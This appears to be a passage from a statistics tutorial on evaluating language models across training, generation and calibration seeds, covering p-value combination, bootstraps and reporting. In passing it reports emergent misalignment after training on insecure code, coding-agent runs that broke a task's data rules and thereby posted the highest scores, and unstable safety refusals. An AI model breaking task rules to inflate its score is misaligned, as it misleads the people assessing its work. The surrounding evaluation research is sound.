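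These limits apply only to the eleven models the developer trained. A claim that the method works for most possible seeds needs a second step. If the method worked for exactly half of all seeds, it would work for nine or more of eleven random seeds 3.3 percent of the time. The developer can use the remaining 1.7 percent of the error allowance for a partial conjunction test with u = 9. With Bonferroni's rule, the ninth-smallest p-value must be below about 0.0058.

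### Counting effects in language processing research

Partial conjunction tests have been used in language processing, though for datasets rather than seeds. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) criticized the common practice of comparing two systems on many datasets and counting the significant results. In 1,000 simulations with 100 independent datasets and no real differences, this count was above zero 96 percent of the time. The partial conjunction limit was above zero in 2.1 percent of simulations with Fisher's method and 0.1 percent with Bonferroni's. When some of the datasets were correlated, these rates rose to 23 percent and 4.6 percent.

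They then reanalyzed published comparisons at the 0.05 level:

| Task | Comparisons | Significant individually | Lower limit, Bonferroni | Lower limit, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence parsing, large gap between systems | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sentence parsing, small gap | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Labeling parts of speech | 23 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Classifying sentiment in reviews | 12 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Judging word similarity | 12 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

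Dror and colleagues consider Fisher's method appropriate for the first three rows, where the datasets are independent, and Bonferroni's for the last two, where some datasets overlap. Fisher's limit can exceed the number of individually significant results because several fairly low p-values are unlikely to occur together by chance. In the second row, the three largest p-values are 0.097, 0.098 and 0.166, which combine to 0.045. The analyst can say that one parser is better on at least five datasets but cannot name all five.

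In the part-of-speech comparison, Dror and colleagues say the newer system is better in six languages, but their own table shows higher accuracy for the older system in three of them (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The p-values evidently measured a difference in either direction. The same problem can arise with seeds, so a claim that most seeds or languages favor one system requires one-sided p-values.

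### Modeling seeds and items together

A t-test on model averages discards the item-level scores. A mixed-effects model keeps them and estimates several sources of variation at once. For two recipes, a suitable model for one score is

score = β + c × (1 if the recipe is new, otherwise 0) + item effect + training-run effect + residual.

The average β and the recipe's advantage c are fixed numbers, while the item and training-run effects are random draws with their own variances. Hagmann and colleagues fit the model twice, once with c free and once with c set to zero, and use a likelihood ratio test to compare how well the two versions explain the data. The same framework can show whether the advantage depends on a property of the items, such as how hard a text is to read.

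Their basic model has a random effect for each sentence but none for each trained model. A claim about training recipes also requires a random effect for each training run. Without it, the model treats a shift common to all items as independent noise on each item, the same error as in the example with the 28 percent false-positive rate.

In a set of slides, Riezler and Hagmann show how a conclusion can change when the analysis covers more training runs. They studied a translation system fine-tuned on human feedback. With three training seeds, two forms of feedback improved the translation of very long sentences, with p-values of 0.0003 and 0.00000004. They then trained 768 models for each form of feedback, combining three seeds with different learning rates and dropout settings, and every p-value was above 0.05. Most of the added variation came from deliberate changes to the settings, so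 the second analysis tests whether feedback helps on average over that whole range, which may matter little to a developer who knows which settings to use.

Riezler and Hagmann also point out that ordinary bootstrap and permutation tests compare only one selected pair of systems. A two-level bootstrap extends the idea to recipes:

1. Draw trained models at random, with replacement, from those available for each recipe.
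2. Draw items at random, with replacement, and use the same items for every model.
3. Compute the difference between the recipes' average scores.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the standard deviation of the differences as the standard error.

This version suits training seeds because they are crossed with the items. Repeated answers are nested within items, so the analyst draws items first and then draws answers separately for each item. Homan and colleagues use a nested method like this and contrast it with the crossed version, known as the pigeonhole bootstrap.

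Resampling only one source of variation understates the total variation. In Sälevä and colleagues' XQUAD results for gemma2-9b, resampling the questions but not the model's answers would have understated the standard deviation within a language by about a fifth.

For claims about recipes, both mixed-effects models and the two-level bootstrap need more than a handful of training runs. With three models per recipe and much more variation between seeds than item noise, a nominal 5 percent likelihood ratio test has a false-positive rate of about 13 percent, because its usual threshold assumes a large sample. A one-sided test that uses the bootstrap standard error and a normal threshold has a rate of about 12.5 percent, partly because resampling three models understates their variance by a third. With so few models, the t-test on their averages is safer.

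## When does a stable verdict hide unstable results?

Two evaluations can have the same combined p-value even if one gives similar results in every run and the other swings between strong evidence and none. Suppose 55 percent of an evaluation's runs give a p-value of 0.001 and the other 45 percent give 0.6. The median is 0.001, so the combined p-value is 0.002, the same as if every run had given 0.001.

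The doubled median depends only on the middle of the sorted p-values, and here the middle is close to a large gap. If the two shares were reversed, the median would be 0.6 and the combined p-value would be 1. An analyst who draws 1,001 runs from the original mixture will almost always get 0.002, by the same binomial calculation as for splits, so the verdict is stable even though the runs disagree as much as before.

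Other rules also reduce the runs to a single number. The adaptive rule gives 0.007, and twice the average gives 0.54. The average responds to the high p-values, but runs that all gave 0.27 would also produce 0.54.

### When does the spread matter?

Differences in results between random splits of one dataset usually matter little. The analyst created them by splitting the data, the model's answers are the same in every split, and nobody will ever use an individual split in practice.

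In the Gaussian model with a correlation of 0.5, if the median p-value is 0.001, about 95 percent of splits give a p-value between 0.000004 and 0.04. A p-value of 0.6 or more would occur in about one in a million splits, so if nearly half the splits give 0.6, as in the example, the pattern needs another explanation. A few influential items may be deciding the result, or the fitting may be failing on some splits.

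Spread between generation seeds or training seeds is different because each generation seed produces an output a user could receive, and each training seed produces a model a developer could release. If a safety training method works with 55 percent of training seeds and does nothing with the other 45 percent, that inconsistency is the main finding.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found this kind of variation in emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. They trained 12 open models on secure code and on insecure code, using two seeds, and had another model rate the alignment of the models' responses to 240 prompts from 0 to 10. Two models were significantly less aligned after training on insecure code with both seeds. Three were significantly less aligned with only one seed, and the other seven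 with neither.

For Llama-3.1-70B, one of the three, the rating was 0.99 points lower with one seed (not significant) and 2.06 points lower with the other (p < 0.001). Doubling the lower median of these two p-values gives less than 0.002, but doubling their average, which software usually reports as the median, gives more than 0.05. A developer could not tell from either number how often this training produces a misaligned model. Two seeds are too few to estimate that, because one case in two trials is compatible with any rate from about 1 to 99 percent.

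The two seeds may also differ less than their verdicts suggest. If the two estimates are independent, have the same standard error and come from ordinary two-sided tests, the gap between them is at most 1.5 times its own standard error, which chance could easily explain.

### Will the verdict hold on fresh items?

A verdict that stays the same under new splits may still change with new items. The table shows the chance that two analysts reach opposite verdicts in the Gaussian model, with a correlation of 0.5 and a one-sided level of 0.05. This worked example assumes very many splits for the doubled median.

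| Effect (μ) | Single split, same items | Single split, fresh items | Doubled median, same items | Doubled median, fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 49% | almost 0 | 38% |
| 2.5 | 22% | 32% | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 12% | 16% | almost 0 | 13% |

At μ = 2.5, the median rule rejects the null hypothesis for 77.8 percent of datasets. Two analysts with fresh samples therefore disagree with probability 2 × 0.778 × 0.222, or about 35 percent. Disagreement is slightly more likely than with single splits, even though the doubled median almost never changes its verdict when the same items are split again.

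Analysts can reduce this disagreement by adding items, but not by adding splits. If the effect size stays the same, each analyst would need about 78 percent more items to cut the disagreement on fresh samples from 35 to 5 percent.

Fresh items from the same population are also a fairly easy test. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had AI coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. The resulting programs clearly beat the starting code on a million unseen flights from the same year as the data the agents used to check their work. On a million flights from the following year, they kept only a third of that gain. Sampling noise is negligible with so many flights, so the loss comes from the change of year, which repeated tests on the first year's flights could not have revealed.

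Agreement between runs also doesn't rule out a weak comparison that they all share. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether a model that follows a misleading hint uses the hint again when it explains its answer. For one model, editing the internal activations along a direction linked to the hint had a larger effect than editing along a random direction, and the interval for the difference excluded zero with all three seeds. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The seeds agreed because they all used a random direction as the comparison, which was too easy to beat.

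### How much do results change from run to run?

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models with 20 generation seeds each. Two of the three mathematics benchmarks, AIME'24 and AMC'23, have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 points. The paper reports a standard deviation between seeds of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because the standard deviation for 30 independent answers cannot exceed 9.1 points. In the paper's later results with ten seeds, the largest standard deviation on AIME'24 is 8.9 points.

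With other settings fixed, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top_p, a setting that excludes unlikely words, moved it by up to 8. Running the same model on five computer clusters gave AIME'24 scores up to 8 points apart. Some of that is noise, since the highest and lowest of five ten-seed averages would differ by about 4 points by chance if the seeds have a standard deviation of 5.5. Instruction-tuned models consistently scored lower without the prompt format they saw in training. Switching evaluation software usually changed the result by 1 or 2 points, but by 4.5 for one model.

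This much variation can make a model look improved when it isn't. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from a small DeepSeek model. Most showed no meaningful gain. The clearest exception, DeepScaleR, averaged 37.0 percent on AIME'24, compared with 28.7 percent for the original.

Scores on larger benchmarks vary less between runs, but still enough to matter when an improvement is small. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times per setup on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models, each at two temperatures and with two scaffolds, the programs that let a model use tools. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. Scores still varied at temperature zero, because the software that runs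 the models introduces small numerical differences. These can make an agent's runs diverge within the first few percent of its output.

An effect can be smaller than the variation between runs even when the evidence for it is very strong. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran three agents 52 times each with a larger and a smaller model. The larger model's average gain was 7.1 standard errors from zero, but the smaller model won 28 percent of comparisons between one run with each model. A tiny p-value is compatible with frequent reversals because additional runs shrink the standard error of the average gain without reducing the variation between individual runs.

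Compressing a model can introduce another kind of random seed. Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and many methods for doing this use a random sample of text to calibrate the result. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two such methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on four models and two benchmarks. Both methods received the same calibration texts, drawn with five seeds. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method changed with the seed.

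On MMLU, the standard deviation between calibration seeds was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from sampling items, using the more variable method for each model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two were similar. Suppose a developer compresses a model once and tests on MMLU whether the method's average accuracy is above a fixed target, accounting only for the error from sampling items. If the true average is exactly on target, a nominal 5 percent one-sided test gives a false positive 19 percent of the time at the lower ratio and 39 percent at the higher one, assuming normal errors.

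Scoring can affect results more than any seed. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from one model's text, and the model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 23 to 57 percent.

### Why can a score be stable when the answers are not?

A stable overall score can also hide instability in individual answers. Across five runs of one coding agent in *AgentLens* (2026), the quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed the formal checks on every run in 15, failed them on every run in one, and passed on some runs but not others in the remaining 16.

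Similar patterns occur elsewhere. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an LLM judge rated the same answers twice under the same instructions. The total score moved by about a point, but 21.2 percent of the individual outcomes changed. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tests agents on scientific software, and 28.0 percent of its model-task pairs had both a success and a failure within three attempts.

| Comparison | Change in the total | Change in individual items |
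|---|---|---|
| Five runs of one coding agent (*AgentLens*) | Standard deviation of 0.94 points | 16 of 32 scenarios had mixed results |
| An LLM judge run twice (*Behind Aggregate Scores*) | About 1 point | 21.2% of outcomes changed |
| One coding agent on SWE-bench Verified (Bjarnason and colleagues) | Standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs | About 37% of tasks had mixed results in five attempts |
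| Two compressed versions of one model on GSM8K (Singh) | 0.58 points | 17.7% of items changed between right and wrong |

Totals vary less than individual results because independent changes mostly cancel. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 200 tasks and always gets the same result on the other 300, its score has a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points. Singh found 145 published comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of them, the two models got different items right.

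This instability matters to a user who gives an agent one task and depends on the result, though a developer who cares only about average accuracy can ignore it. For the SWE-bench agent in the table, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that a single attempt succeeds 34.4 percent of the time. At least one of five attempts succeeds on 52.9 percent of tasks, and all five succeed on 15.5 percent.

### When does a rare failure matter more than the typical run?

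The doubled median is least useful when the concern is a rare failure. Suppose a training method leaves a serious flaw in 10 percent of the models it produces, and a developer trains many models and tests each one for the flaw. The tests give tiny p-values for the flawed models and uniformly distributed ones for the rest. The combined p-value is then about 0.89, which does not reveal the flaw. Bonferroni's rule is a better choice for finding out whether the flaw ever occurs. With 101 models and a smallest p-value of one in a million, it gives about 0.0001.

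In the flight-delay experiment's main comparison of six pairings of agent and model, ten of 312 runs broke the task's data rules, and these ten included the seven highest scores. Removing the ten runs lowered the best score substantially but hardly changed the differences between the pairings' averages. At the average rate, someone who ran an agent five times would have about an 85 percent chance of seeing no rule-breaking runs.

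Safety tests often use one response per prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and sampled responses to each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of the requests. When only the seed varied, it changed for 5 to 12 percent at temperature zero and 13 to 24 percent at temperature one.

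Some of these changes came from the judge rather than the model. Instability also varied by topic. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89 percent were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. The overall rate of instability therefore depends heavily on which requests the benchmark includes.

Twenty responses are far too few to find the rarest failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some requests led to harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples. If 10,000 independent responses contain no failure, the 95 percent upper limit for the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A service that handles a million such requests a day could still have 300 failures in that time. Larger evaluations have this limit too. According to *Quantifying Behavioral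 Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's method of simulating a model's deployment becomes imprecise when the behavior is rare enough.

### Is one combined number enough?

There are good reasons to base a decision on one combined number. A developer has to release an update or hold it back, and a list of 101 p-values doesn't settle which without a decision rule. Fixing that rule in advance also leaves less room to pick a convenient seed. In the example with the 55 and 45 percent, a developer who was free to choose could quote a run with a p-value of 0.001, and a critic could quote one with 0.6.

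These are reasons to fix the rule before seeing the results. The developer can still publish the individual runs afterwards without affecting the false-positive rate, as long as the verdict comes from the registered rule.

Different readers also need different numbers. In three of Singh's eight combinations, individual seeds disagreed about which compression method was better, but the winner on the five-seed average stayed the same in more than 95 percent of bootstrap resamples. A researcher who compares the methods in general can use the average. A company that compresses its model once, with one seed, may well end up with the worse result. (With only five seeds, the resampling itself is a rough guide.)

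### What to report beside the combined p-value

The full list of p-values, or a plot of it, shows the spread most directly. The share at or below the chosen level is useful but can mislead by itself. Suppose every run has the same true effect and independent noise, and each test has 55 percent power. Then 55 percent of the runs are significant, just as in the example, although no seed is better than another. The p-values would be spread out smoothly in this case, with a quarter below 0.007 and a quarter above 0.14, whereas two clusters with nothing between them would suggest two kinds of run.

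The effect in each run should appear next to its p-value. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists how much a new way of generating answers to 600 mathematics problems improved on a standard method with each of five seeds: 3.51, 1.68, 1.74, 1.68 and 1.69 points. The mean is 2.06, but four of the improvements were close together and the other was about twice as large. The paper states that these figures describe sensitivity to sampling on a fixed set of problems, not statistical significance.

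To compute an interval for the average effect from repeated answers to the same items, engineers at the job-search company Indeed recommend the cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws items at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each chosen item, and recomputes the score, repeating the process several thousand times. In their simulation with 200 items, five answers per item and a true accuracy of 70 percent, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value 95.2 percent of the time. A nested bootstrap, which also resamples the answers within each item, made the intervals 31 percent wider than necessary.

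In the same simulation, when the engineers scored the majority answer instead of each single answer, the intervals almost never contained 70 percent, because they were now estimating a different quantity. With two possible labels, a majority of three answers that are each right 70 percent of the time is right about 78 percent of the time. That figure is correct for a product that takes a majority vote, but not for one that answers once.

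Variance should be reported separately for each source, because each source has a different remedy. In Sälevä and colleagues' results for gemma2-9b, about 95 percent of the variance of a single language's score comes from the choice of language, so more seeds would hardly reduce it. *CyclicJudge* (2026) finds that the choice of judge causes more than 94 percent of the variance in MT-Bench scores under its default setup. Individual test scenarios vary more than judges do, but averaging over many scenarios removes most of that variation.

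For agents, the analyst can check the stability of more than the final score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes separate measures for whether, from run to run, an agent succeeds consistently, takes similar steps, and has similar costs.

Readers also need to know how many seeds the analyst used, how the analyst chose them, and what happened to failed runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten generation seeds for small benchmarks. Studies that vary the training seed can require more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the spread between three training runs of one model implies that detecting the largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. When only a few seeds are feasible, showing each result is better than computing a standard error from them. *Nudgeability*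 (2026) does this with three seeds. In several experiments, its estimates for individual seeds fell on both sides of a 50 percent threshold, which the pooled values alone would have hidden.

Raw results for each item and run would let others check all of this. Singh looked for these results for 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none of the sources had released them for the tasks in question.

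These additions make the problem obvious in the opening example. Suppose that evaluation uses 100 training seeds and one-sided tests, with a standard error of 1 percentage point within each run. The table compares it with an evaluation in which every run gives a p-value of 0.001.

| Reported result | Every run gives 0.001 | 55 runs give 0.001 and 45 give 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined p-value | 0.002 | 0.002 |
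| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the p-values | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.6 |
| Runs at or below 0.05 | 100 | 55 |
| Average effect | 3.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Standard deviation of the effect between runs | 0 | 1.7 points |

In the mixed case, the effect is 3.1 points in 55 runs and slightly negative in the other 45, so no run is near the average of 1.6 points. For the items in the test, the 95 percent interval for the average effect over seeds is 1.3 to 1.9 points. If chance in the choice of items affected all the runs alike, the interval for new items is much wider, from −0.4 to 3.6 points. The share of all possible seeds that would give a significant result on these items could be from 45 to 65 percent, so even 100 training runs don't establish that most seeds would.
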